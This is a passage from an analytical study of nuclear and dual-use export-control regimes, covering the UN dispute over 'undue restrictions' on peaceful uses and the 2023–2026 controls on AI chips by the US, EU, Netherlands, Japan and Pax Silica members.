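None of the groups is known to have published its reasons for turning a country down. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's Seoul statement recorded that members had discussed participation by non-NPT states and would continue to do so. It also declared "firm support" for the NPT, as NDTV's *Persistent Procedural Hurdles Created By One Country* (2016) reported, from which India could infer that being outside the treaty had counted against it. Williams (2016) found that autumn that members had released little information because the talks were sensitive. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) attributes each denial of India and Pakistan to their being outside the NPT. This oversimplifies what happened, since members disagreed about whether belonging to the treaty was a requirement.

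In practice, a candidate learns more if it has friendly members in the group. India received an account of a closed meeting within hours, while Pakistan's foreign ministry relied on press reports for information about a draft that would have set the terms of Pakistan's own application. The Australia Group's procedure handles this better, because members examining an application can put specific questions to the candidate, directly or through the chair, and the candidate can answer before anyone decides.

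The nuclear group could do the same without opening its meetings. Its members might find it hard to agree on a written reason, since one government may object because of the NPT and another because of a regional rivalry it would rather not put on paper. But a chair could list the objections without saying who made them. Grossi's covering note came close to this by naming safeguards, the NPT's aims and nuclear testing as the areas where members' ideas converged, though he sent it to the members rather than publishing it.

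## The dispute in the United Nations over export controls and peaceful uses

An excluded state that wants a supplier group to change its rules needs every member to agree. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto, although the Assembly can only make recommendations. China took the dispute to the Assembly in the autumn of 2021 with a draft resolution on peaceful uses of technology. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Ethiopia. Most belong to no supplier group, but China, Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Russia also belongs to the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement.

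### Resolution 76/234

The General Assembly adopted resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the United Nations voting record. The resolution takes its central phrase from Article IV of the NPT and widens it. The treaty covers its parties' use of nuclear energy, while the resolution recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, in line with their international obligations. Buyers of rocket engines or machine tools, who have no treaty article to support their claims, could now cite the resolution.

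Two passages in the preamble clearly refer to the supplier groups without naming them. The Assembly noted with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist. It also emphasised that control arrangements should be transparent, open to all states, and free of restrictions on technology that developing countries need for peaceful purposes. No supplier group could meet this standard as written, because it would have to admit the states whose weapons programmes it was set up to obstruct. The Assembly also did not say who should decide whether a purpose is peaceful, which was the whole problem in the case of India's cryogenic engine.

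The operative paragraphs are much milder. The Assembly urged states not to keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". The suppliers think their restrictions are compatible, so they could agree to this without issuing any more licences. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, including examples of undue restrictions, and to report the following year.

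### Complaints from inside and outside the groups

The Secretary-General's 2022 report of the same title contains replies from 32 governments and the European Union. Although the Assembly had asked about restrictions on developing countries, 21 of the 32 governments belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

China and Russia, the two most prominent sponsors and both members of the nuclear group, complained mainly about what other governments did on their own. China listed seven "wrong practices" by unnamed states, including blacklists of foreign companies, catch-all controls that block unlisted goods, visa refusals for scientists, and excessive limits on technology transfer in fields such as semiconductors and artificial intelligence. Only one of the seven concerned the supplier groups themselves, which China said some states wanted to turn into a new CoCom. Russia, writing ten weeks after its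 full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attacked unilateral sanctions and accused certain countries of using controls to drive competitors out of the market. Like Western governments, it defended export control itself as permissive rather than restrictive.

China criticised the groups for still lacking inclusiveness and transparency despite their outreach. It argued that control lists affect every country's interests, so exporters, importers and users should negotiate them together. It wanted the groups to explain to the General Assembly why they had tightened a control and to ask other states for their views. It also suggested looking into a universal regime, set up through the Assembly, to discuss common export rules and lists.

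If the groups accepted the request for explanations, an excluded state could find out why an item had been added to a list. China was well placed to press for this inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where it has a vote, but it was one of the two members Reitmann expected to resist greater openness most. China also encouraged the groups to admit "all interested and eligible States" while holding up India's admission to the nuclear group on the ground that India is outside the NPT. The two positions are consistent if states outside the NPT are not "eligible", a word the groups' defenders would also use.

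Pakistan, which is outside the groups, called them "exclusive supplier cartels" whose members hold back technology from states that have accepted the same non-proliferation duties but have no voice in the rules. It cited as unfair the 2008 waiver for India, refusals of basic items used in health, safety and education, and lists of countries whose orders members refuse by default. It claimed that such refusals happen even when the buyer offers to let inspectors check the goods after delivery. Pakistan wanted a UN mechanism to review refusals, which would give buyers a hearing that no supplier group offers. But it did not identify any refused order, and its appeal to the NPT's bargain is awkward because it has never joined the treaty.

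Egypt, which has joined the NPT, had a better claim. It objected that suppliers had built the groups outside the UN's negotiating bodies, so the groups need not reflect the interests of the wider membership. It also rejected attempts to make an Additional Protocol a condition of nuclear cooperation. Saudi Arabia also wanted suppliers to give NPT parties nuclear technology without adding conditions that are not in the treaty, but it called on states outside the treaty to accept full inspection.

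Cuba gave the most detailed evidence of harm. It put the damage to its health sector at 198.3 million dollars between April and December 2020, and said it had failed to obtain 32 pieces of equipment and supplies related to its COVID-19 vaccines. It blamed the American embargo, which bars foreign companies from selling it medical technology with more than 10 per cent American content. No supplier group adopted that rule. Much of the burden on development described in the replies also came from national sanctions, which would remain if the groups dissolved.

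The Philippines, also outside the groups, took a position between the two camps. It did not consider the groups' controls undue restrictions, and it had based its national list on the European Union's lists, which incorporate the groups' lists. But it wanted the groups to share more information. The restrictions it worried about were unilateral ones imposed for political ends, and it gave the example of rare earth metals, of which China is the dominant supplier.

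### The members' reply

Australia, which permanently chairs the Australia Group, gave the suppliers' longest reply. It said there was no evidence that any government had ever refused an export for peaceful purposes because of its cooperation in an export-control group. Canada and the European Union added that the Security Council's reviews of Resolution 1540 had found no undue restrictions.

Both arguments are weaker than they sound. The members share their refusal notices only with each other, so outsiders could not produce the evidence that Australia said was missing. Since every refusal is formally one government's decision, a member can always deny that the group caused it, even when the licensing officer acted on another member's notice. The reviews of Resolution 1540 examine how well states carry out their duty to control exports, and were not set up to hear buyers' complaints.

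Australia had a better argument about the effects of the resolution. Licensing officers rely on other members' information to clear honest buyers as well as to catch dishonest ones. If members feared that the UN would force them to disclose what they shared, they would share less, and officers with less information would refuse more licences out of caution. This is plausible if disclosure means publishing refusal notices or intelligence, but it hardly applies to China's request that members explain changes to their lists.

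The resolution contains no UN arrangement for approving licences. The United States warned that such an arrangement would replace national decisions with multilateral ones, which would be a real loss for a government outvoted on a sale it believed was dangerous. Pakistan's proposed review of refusals came closer to such an arrangement than anything China had suggested.

Australia offered help with applying the rules rather than a say in making them, and suggested that the UN could arrange training for states with weak export controls. The European Union described its own programmes, including centres of excellence in 64 countries. In their outreach, the export-control groups also offer help rather than a say in the rules.

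### How often suppliers refuse

Among the suppliers, only the European Union gave figures, and it said that the data spoke for itself. In 2019 its members refused 603 exports, worth 0.02 per cent of the Union's exports to the rest of the world. The share for 2020, which Reitmann cites, was 0.03 per cent.

The refusal rate is much higher as a share of controlled trade. Nearly all exports are cars, medicines, food and other goods that need no licence, so officials had no opportunity to refuse them. The Union also reported that controlled trade came to just over 50 billion euros, or 2.2 per cent of its exports. Dividing the published rate of 0.02 per cent by 2.2 per cent gives a refusal rate of about 0.9 per cent of controlled trade by value, about 45 times the published figure. If controlled trade had the same share of exports in 2020, the rate that year was about 1.4 per cent. The nuclear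 group's old refusal rate of 0.66 per cent is of the same order of magnitude, although it counts licences rather than euros.

A refusal rate of about one euro in a hundred is still low enough to support the members' claim that they approve nearly everything, but it doesn't rule out discrimination, because it is an average over all buyers. If a twentieth of controlled trade went to countries that worry licensing officers, and all the refusals fell on them, those countries would lose about 18 per cent of their orders by value while the overall rate stayed at 0.9 per cent. This example is invented, and the real distribution may be far milder. The Union could settle the matter by publishing refusals and applications for each destination, but it gave the Secretary-General only totals.

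Any refusal rate also leaves out orders that buyers never place and orders that manufacturers turn down to avoid months of paperwork. Cuba said in its reply that the German companies Sartorius and Merck stopped shipping laboratory supplies to it in 2020 because of the tightened American embargo. If the companies simply stopped selling, the lost orders would not appear among European refusals. But the missing orders do not all support the critics' case, because some would have come from weapons programmes, which the controls are meant to discourage.

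The European figure also covers only one group of exporters. It does not include American licences, although American restrictions on semiconductors were probably China's main complaint.

### Four resolutions and their votes

The General Assembly adopted a successor, resolution 77/96, on 7 December 2022, and another, resolution 79/80, on 2 December 2024. The vote on resolution 79/80 was 105 in favour and 53 against, with 24 abstentions.

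| | December 2021 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 78 | 105 |
| Against | 53 | 53 |
| Abstained | 32 | 24 |
| Did not vote | 30 | 11 |

Support for China's side rose from 78 votes in 2021 to 105 three years later. Norway could correctly say in its 2022 reply that a majority of the 193 member states did not support the resolution, but 105 votes is a majority. The number of votes against did not change, so the 27 additional votes correspond to a fall of 8 in abstentions and of 19 in governments that cast no vote. The 2021 vote took place on Christmas Eve, so some of the increase may only reflect higher attendance.

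The number of sponsors was almost the same in 2024 as in 2021, but many of the governments were different. According to the United Nations report on the committee stage in 2024, China submitted the draft with 27 other governments. Eight of the sponsors, including Nigeria, Rwanda, Mali and Niger, had not sponsored the 2021 text. Seven of the 2021 sponsors, including Algeria, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, were missing, although governments can add their names after a draft is submitted. Russia, Belarus and Pakistan sponsored both texts.

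In 2026 China submitted a fourth text, which the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, approved at the end of October. *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the text called for a stronger UN role and urged states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their obligations. The full Assembly had adopted it by 4 December. Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过 外交部：构筑“科技铁幕”不得人心* (2026) reports that Mao's colleague Guo Jiakun said the vote showed how unpopular it was to abuse export controls and build a technological "iron curtain". Guo described the vote as high but gave no total.

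Guo also linked the resolution to artificial intelligence, which he said was widening the technological gap between rich and poor countries. A few days earlier, in November, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, had adopted a separate Russian draft on AI. It warned against a handful of companies and states monopolising the technology and left out military uses. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

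In 2022 Australia had recommended the Second Committee as a better place to promote technology for development, because security disputes would not get in the way. But the Russian draft met about as much opposition in that committee as China's had in the full Assembly. Vedomosti noted that 140 countries supported a Chinese resolution of July 2024 on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Many governments that vote against Russian or Chinese complaints about monopoly or undue restrictions are evidently willing to endorse cooperation in general terms.

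### The 2026 review conference

The Non-Aligned Movement, a caucus of about 120 mostly developing countries, took up the issue before the Assembly's resolutions did. China noted in its 2022 reply that the movement had protested against undue restrictions on peaceful uses at every summit since the one in Durban in 1998. At NPT review conferences, its members can appeal to a treaty right rather than an Assembly recommendation, and the suppliers have to deal with them as fellow parties. The conferences work by consensus, so supplier states can keep criticism out of the final document, just as non-aligned states can keep out praise for the guidelines.

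The 2026 conference ended without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so neither side got its language into an agreed text. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also ended without consensus, so the 2010 document remains the parties' latest agreed position. Egypt cited it in 2022 for the principle that others should respect each party's choices about its fuel cycle, and suppliers can cite its passage encouraging parties to draw on multilaterally agreed guidelines.

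### Votes as evidence about outreach

The rise from 78 votes to 105 is weak evidence that years of briefings failed. A government may vote for a resolution on development and peaceful uses because it likes the subject, wants China's goodwill or follows its regional group, and still copy the supplier groups' lists into its own law. The 53 votes against are equally weak evidence that the briefings succeeded. Their number is close to the nuclear group's 48 members, and the replies to the Secretary-General suggest that most of them came from members defending their own arrangements.

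A fairer test would compare governments that attended the briefings with similar governments that did not, to see whether their votes or statements diverged. Outsiders cannot do this for the Wassenaar Arrangement because it does not name its outreach partners. They could try it with the states that have adhered to the nuclear guidelines, which the nuclear group now lists, though those states were probably supportive before anyone briefed them.

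The written replies are a little more informative than the votes. The Philippines used the groups' lists, defended their purpose and was exploring membership in one of them. Outreach aims at this kind of outcome, but the Philippines gave other reasons in its reply. It tied its 2015 export-control law to Resolution 1540 and hoped membership would attract investment in high technology.

China's case is harder to reconcile with the idea that better explanations would settle the dispute. China held five rounds of talks with the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Australia wrote that the Australia Group had frequently visited and consulted China. In 2022 China said that it valued the groups' lists and drew on them. It understood the rules well and had helped to write some of them, yet it led the campaign to change how they were made.

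## AI chip controls agreed outside the supplier groups, 2023–2026

In 2022 China complained to the UN about excessive limits on semiconductors, among other things. Most of the rules that have since cut China off from the most advanced chips come from outside the four supplier groups. AI developers train and run their models on specialised processors that perform trillions of multiplications a second. American companies design most of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make them with equipment from a few firms, mainly in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. On 7 October 2022 the United States imposed controls on the chips and the equipment without waiting for any other government.

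### Why Washington did not go through Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement already controlled some of this equipment, including the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered from ASML in 2018. The United States lobbied against that sale, and ASML was cooperating with American restrictions by 2019, according to a European Parliament briefing reported in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Although the group had decided which machines needed a licence, the United States and the Netherlands settled this case between themselves.

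Adding AI chips and newer equipment to the Wassenaar list would have required every member's consent, including Russia's. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) mentions reports that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies in the group. Although 26 of the EU's 27 member states belong to Wassenaar, its discussions are confidential, so the Commission cited testimony that Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, had given to a US Senate committee.

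The European Commission was blunter in September 2025, when it wrote in the memorandum introducing its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of 8.9.2025* (2025) that the groups had changed few control-list entries in 2024 because of "the behaviour of Russia" since its invasion of Ukraine. It did not list the proposals that Russia had blocked or give Russia's reasons. Wassenaar's members still adopted some new controls in 2023 and 2024.

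Washington had reasons besides Russia's veto for its decision. It was aiming at China, whereas Wassenaar's members declare that they target no state, and many of them sold a great deal to China. It also wanted to act quickly. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the decision to move alone as a gamble. American companies were strong enough to disrupt China's chip industry for a while, but the plan could have failed badly if Dutch and Japanese companies had replaced the lost American sales. Washington therefore needed agreement from two governments rather than 41. Kissinger had reasoned similarly in 1974, when he chose a small meeting of nuclear exporters over a large one.

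### The understanding of January 2023

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan concluded their talks in Washington on 27 January 2023. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to join the United States in barring some shipments of their most advanced machinery to China, according to people familiar with the agreement quoted in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* (Swanson, 2023). Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) named ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies affected, and reported that the governments planned no public announcement. Dawn reported that the Dutch foreign ministry and Japan's trade ministry declined to comment. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word for the result. The three governments have not published a text.

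The Netherlands and Japan put the agreement into effect through national law. In March both governments announced new controls, but neither named China as the target or mentioned an agreement with the United States. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* suggests that they probably wanted to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. Japan adopted its controls on 23 May and the Netherlands on 23 June.

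Within five months of the talks, a Chinese importer could read which machines needed a licence. Importing states in the 1970s had waited more than two years for the nuclear suppliers' guidelines. But the chip suppliers published only their own national rules, not any agreement among themselves, as the nuclear suppliers eventually did. Outsiders still do not know whether the Dutch and Japanese promised Washington to refuse particular buyers, or what they received in return.

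#### China's responses

In December 2022 China requested consultations with the United States at the World Trade Organization, a step that most excluded states cannot take or seldom take. WTO rules oblige a government to reply to such a request, unlike the rules of any supplier group. The United States replied, but maintained that national security was not a matter for the WTO to judge.

China could also restrict its own exports, which a country that only imports cannot do. On 3 July 2023, ten days after the Dutch controls, it adopted controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. It added advanced drones and graphite by September. China supplies much of the world's output of these materials, so its customers had to take the controls seriously.

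#### Pressure on the smaller suppliers

The understanding did not bind the United States. In October 2023, according to WorldECR, it unilaterally extended its controls to two older generations of lithography equipment that only the Dutch company ASML made. It could do this because American law reaches some goods made abroad. Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) explains that the October 2022 controls had widened the "foreign direct product" rules, which apply American licensing to certain foreign-made items.

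In its White Paper, the European Commission said that states such as the Netherlands face pressure from allies to adopt controls based on the allies' own view of the risk, and threats of retaliation from the countries those controls would affect.

The cartel charge only partly fits this understanding. American equipment makers had a commercial interest in it, because they had already lost Chinese sales and stood to lose more if foreign rivals replaced them. But companies in all three countries gave up revenue, and the smallest supplier seems to have been persuaded rather than rewarded. An excluded state could more accurately complain that one dominant seller sets the terms and gets the others to accept them.

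### How the EU listed items that Wassenaar had not

Like the Netherlands, Spain acted alone, adopting national controls on quantum computers and other emerging technologies in May 2023. Other EU governments followed. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, the Commission publishes these national lists so that other member states can apply them too. It published the latest compilation in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

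Exporters could legally get around national controls. The Commission gave the example of a Spanish company that cannot export a controlled product from Spain to a country outside the Union. The company can still sell the product freely to a customer in a member state that does not control it, and that customer can legally export it. Many governments applied each other's lists by notifying exporters individually instead of publishing a rule, so outsiders could not tell which controls applied where.

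A common EU list would close this gap, but Article 17(1) of the regulation lets the Commission amend the list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the supplier groups or through treaties. If Russia blocked an entry in Wassenaar, the Commission had no Wassenaar commitment on which to base an EU entry.

In its White Paper, the Commission proposed two ways around this. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament could pass new legislation, which would be slow. Alternatively, the member states could take on the commitments internationally without waiting for Wassenaar's consensus, and notify the Commission. The Commission could then add the items itself by a delegated act, a form of EU law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

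The member states chose the second way. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had all accepted "further commitments" to control additional items. The Commission sent the documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June, consulted the member states' export-control experts a week later and adopted the new list on 8 September. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected within the two months allowed, and the list took effect on 15 November. The new entries have numbers in the 500s, such as 3A501 for chips and 3B501 for chipmaking equipment, to distinguish them from entries agreed by the supplier groups. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, called the change a significant shift away from relying on international consensus, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

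The member states repeated the procedure on 15 April 2026. The additions included less powerful data-centre chips, several kinds of equipment for EUV lithography, and tools for cleaning individual wafers. They took effect on 20 November 2026.

#### What is public about the commitments

Anyone can read the resulting law. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) fills 251 pages in the Official Journal and defines each item in technical detail. It binds all 27 EU member states directly, whereas a supplier group's guidelines are only politically binding.

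Outsiders know the two dates of the commitments behind the law, that every member state accepted them, and which items the law controls as a result. The Commission described the commitments as ones made by Wassenaar members that the group had not yet added to its list. The published law does not reproduce their text or show to whom the member states made them, whether governments outside the EU made the same ones, or whether they include anything about refusing licences.

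Cyprus makes the wording harder to interpret because it is the only EU state outside Wassenaar, so it cannot have accepted a commitment as a Wassenaar member. The regulation's preamble may allow for this, since it says the member states accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The issue matters beyond Cyprus because the Commission's power to add the entries depends on commitments made as members of a group. Helder (2025), in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, interprets the update as implementing controls that the groups had not formally adopted. An exporter who challenged an entry in court could ask whether that is enough, and the judges might then need to see the text.

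In September 2024 the United States published controls on quantum computers and certain chipmaking equipment, along with a licence exemption for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Britain, Japan and several EU states had already introduced similar measures. These similarities suggest that Wassenaar members other than Russia had largely agreed on what to control and then enacted the controls separately.

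The EU's procedure gave more people a say than Wassenaar's does, though few of them were in importing countries. Parliament could have vetoed the list, and the Commission received 23 replies to a public consultation on its White Paper. The EU did not have to consult the states whose companies would now need licences. Norway, which belongs to Wassenaar but not to the EU, had no vote on the new entries but is expected to copy them into its own law (Mondaq, 2026).

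Russia cannot benefit much from its veto in this case. EU sanctions forbid selling Russia anything on the EU's dual-use list, so the ban automatically covered the new entries.

### Checking four Nvidia chips against the EU list

The EU's chip controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), calculated as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillions of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so a buyer can usually calculate TPP by multiplying the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length.

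Since November 2025 the EU has controlled chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. In November 2026 it added chips designed for data centres with a TPP from 1,600 to just under 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. According to the National Law Review, this area includes only dies made with a non-planar process, which builds transistors in three dimensions and is now used by all leading factories.

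The table applies these tests to four Nvidia processors, using their published or widely reported specifications.

| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | On the EU list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Since November 2025 |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Since November 2026 |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | 5,280 | 609 | 8.7 | No, because it is a gaming card |
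| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No, because its density is too low |

For the A100, a data-centre chip launched in 2020, the calculation is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is below 6,000 but inside the new band. Dividing by the chip's die area of 826 square millimetres gives 6.04, just above the 5.92 threshold. A version 3 per cent slower would have fallen below the threshold, so manufacturers have a reason to design chips just under it.

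The regulation requires TPP to be calculated from a chip's speed on dense data. Nvidia also advertises a speed of 624 teraflops for the A100 on sparse data, where the chip skips multiplications by zero. A buyer who used that figure would get a TPP of 9,984 and wrongly conclude that the chip was already on the list in 2025.

The regulation has its own mistake, in one of the two examples that illustrate its threshold of 6,000. The first example, 750 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, is correct. The second, 300 trillion at 16 bits, comes to only 4,800 and should be 375 trillion. The American threshold is 4,800, and the American rule of October 2023 contains the same 16-bit example, so the drafters probably adapted the American note and updated only half of it. Both rules also use the figures 1,600 and 5.92. These similarities are the best public evidence of where the unpublished commitments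 came from.

#### From the list to the licence

An importer in Brazil or Malaysia can calculate from a chip's datasheet whether the EU lists it. But under a catch-all clause, authorities can still require a licence for an unlisted chip, usually by a private letter to the exporter.

Nobody could have predicted from the published thresholds how the US government would treat Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with TPP and density just below the levels at which American rules required a licence. In April 2025 the government sent Nvidia such a letter, telling it that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia announced that it expected to lose up to 5.5 billion dollars. That summer the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

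Whether a listed chip needs an individual licence to leave the EU depends largely on its destination. A standing EU authorisation, EU001, covers eligible exports to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, and exporters who meet its conditions generally do not need an individual licence. Exports to other countries usually need approval from a member state's authorities. An American-designed chip may also need US permission to be shipped from Europe.

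The EU's statistics do not help such buyers much. In 2024 member states authorised exports worth 77.6 billion euros and refused 487 exports worth 0.2 billion euros, about a quarter of 1 per cent of controlled trade by value, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). Member states also granted 18,549 individual licences, so if all the refusals were for individual licences, they refused about one application in 39. Some of the refusals may have concerned other kinds of licence.

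China was the largest destination, with a quarter of the value of individual and general authorisations, so the EU has not closed its market to China. But the Commission could not give a precise breakdown by item or destination for global authorisations, which let one exporter make many shipments and accounted for 47 per cent of the total value. The figures also predate the chip entries, so a buyer cannot use them to estimate how an application for an A100 would fare.

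### Quotas for most of the world: the Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Earlier American controls had focused on China, other countries of concern, and places from which chips might reach them. The new framework would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions that depended on the destination. It would also have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed AI models.

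The framework divided countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Largely unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states | National ceilings, with higher limits for approved data-centre operators |
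| 3 | China, Russia and others, mainly countries under an American arms embargo | Refusal presumed |

The standard ceiling for a tier 2 country was a combined TPP of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards it. A government could get a higher ceiling by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls.

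The supplier groups have always answered the cartel charge by pointing out that they set no quotas. The Diffusion Rule did set quotas, which the United States alone would have imposed on more than a hundred countries. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the most powerful AI systems in trusted countries and to stop China from acquiring chips through third countries, not to raise prices. American chip companies strongly opposed the rule because it would have limited their sales. But the quotas would also have kept most of the world's computing capacity in the United States and a few allied countries, as the department intended.

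Membership of the supplier groups did not guarantee a place in tier 1. Of Wassenaar's 42 members, 23 were in tier 2. India had spent a decade getting into three of the groups but received the same ceiling as countries that belonged to none. The EU was split, with only ten of its 27 member states in tier 1.

On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, expressed concern and argued that the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. Poland and Switzerland also protested. The Commerce Department had invited public comments for 120 days, which gave objectors a formal procedure that those objecting to a supplier group's list do not have.

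The Trump administration dropped the framework before that period ended. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", which was close to what those countries had argued, and would have stifled American innovation, as the chip companies had complained. The companies probably had more influence than the objecting states, but the states still got what they wanted within four months, whereas India's protest against the nuclear group's 2011 enrichment rule achieved nothing.

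Case-by-case deals replaced the ceilings. During Trump's visit to the Gulf that same week, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. Both authorisations exceeded what the small-order exemption would have allowed. Under the Diffusion Rule, a country with less to offer Washington would have had a published allowance. It now has to negotiate one or rely on ordinary licensing.

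### Pax Silica and India's entry

On 12 December 2025 the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington. They agreed to cooperate on the whole supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the meeting without signing, although the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's chip factories are among the hardest parts of that chain to replace.

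Pax Silica's declaration is public but not legally binding. It contains no control list and no common criteria for granting licences, so Pax Silica is not a supplier group in the older sense. An excluded state cannot tell from the declaration whether a particular purchase will be allowed. Signing does not give a government the right to buy chips, though it may help in talks with Washington.

India was not among the founders of Pax Silica, and Indian opposition politicians criticised the government over the omission. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026. India followed on 20 February, during an international AI summit in New Delhi, ten weeks after the first signing. By then it had waited almost ten years for a decision from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China has no vote in Pax Silica, so it could not delay India's entry. The comparison makes Pax Silica look slightly better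 than it should, because a seat in the nuclear group would let India block rule changes, while Pax Silica has no common export rules.

### The American rules and bills of 2026

While the EU was adding chips to its list, the United States loosened its policy towards China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming refusal for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more memory, and began to judge applications case by case. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Among other conditions, exporters must have the chips independently tested in the United States and limit sales to China relative to domestic sales. The department published these rules, so a Chinese company could see which chips had become eligible, but not whether it would receive any.

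Members of Congress from both parties wanted tighter rules. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with major arms sales. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location, to make smuggling harder.

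The House passed another bill that month, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22. Existing controls apply when a chip crosses a border, but a company in an excluded state can rent time on the same chip in a data centre abroad. The bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence for this remote use. It would affect many buyers that have never imported a controlled chip, and they could read the bill and lobby against it before the Senate voted.

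## Proposals for an AI chip suppliers' group

Governments coordinate their chip controls through national laws, unpublished commitments and Pax Silica. Ten more countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. In November its members promised stronger safeguards against illicit transfers of AI technology and planned working groups on weak points in the supply chain, as Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reported. Since 2022 several analysts have proposed a more formal group. They largely agree on which states it needs, but not on what non-members should get.

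### From a second CoCom to an NPT for chips

In *COCOM's daughter?*, published in May 2022, Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, the former official whose Senate testimony the European Commission later cited, called for a fifth supplier group. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) argued that Russia, a member of three of the four existing groups, could block any change to those groups' lists and even its own expulsion. But the allies' response to the invasion of Ukraine had just shown that governments could jointly control goods that were on no group's list.

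Members of the proposed groups would be "techno-democracies" with laws allowing them to restrict exports to a named country, such as China. Most allies had no such laws. In return, members would ease trade with one another, and most American rules on foreign-made goods would stop applying to their exports. The United States took a step in this direction with a licence exemption in 2024. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counted eleven eligible countries.

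Wolf and Weinstein anticipated the cartel charge. They wrote that the group would not be a protectionist tool, but conceded that it would be hard to tell a security control from a trade measure. This would be even harder because one of the group's stated purposes is to counter China's pursuit of economic dominance in key technologies.

Benson and Mouradian's *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* (2023) went further and proposed that the allies also coordinate their industrial strategies. James Lewis, who had experience setting up such groups, was more cautious in CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*. He warned that the allies did not share Washington's concern with preserving American technological dominance. He recommended a small group of states that make the technology, joined by a political agreement like the MTCR's, and thought no ally would again give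 Washington the kind of veto it had in CoCom.

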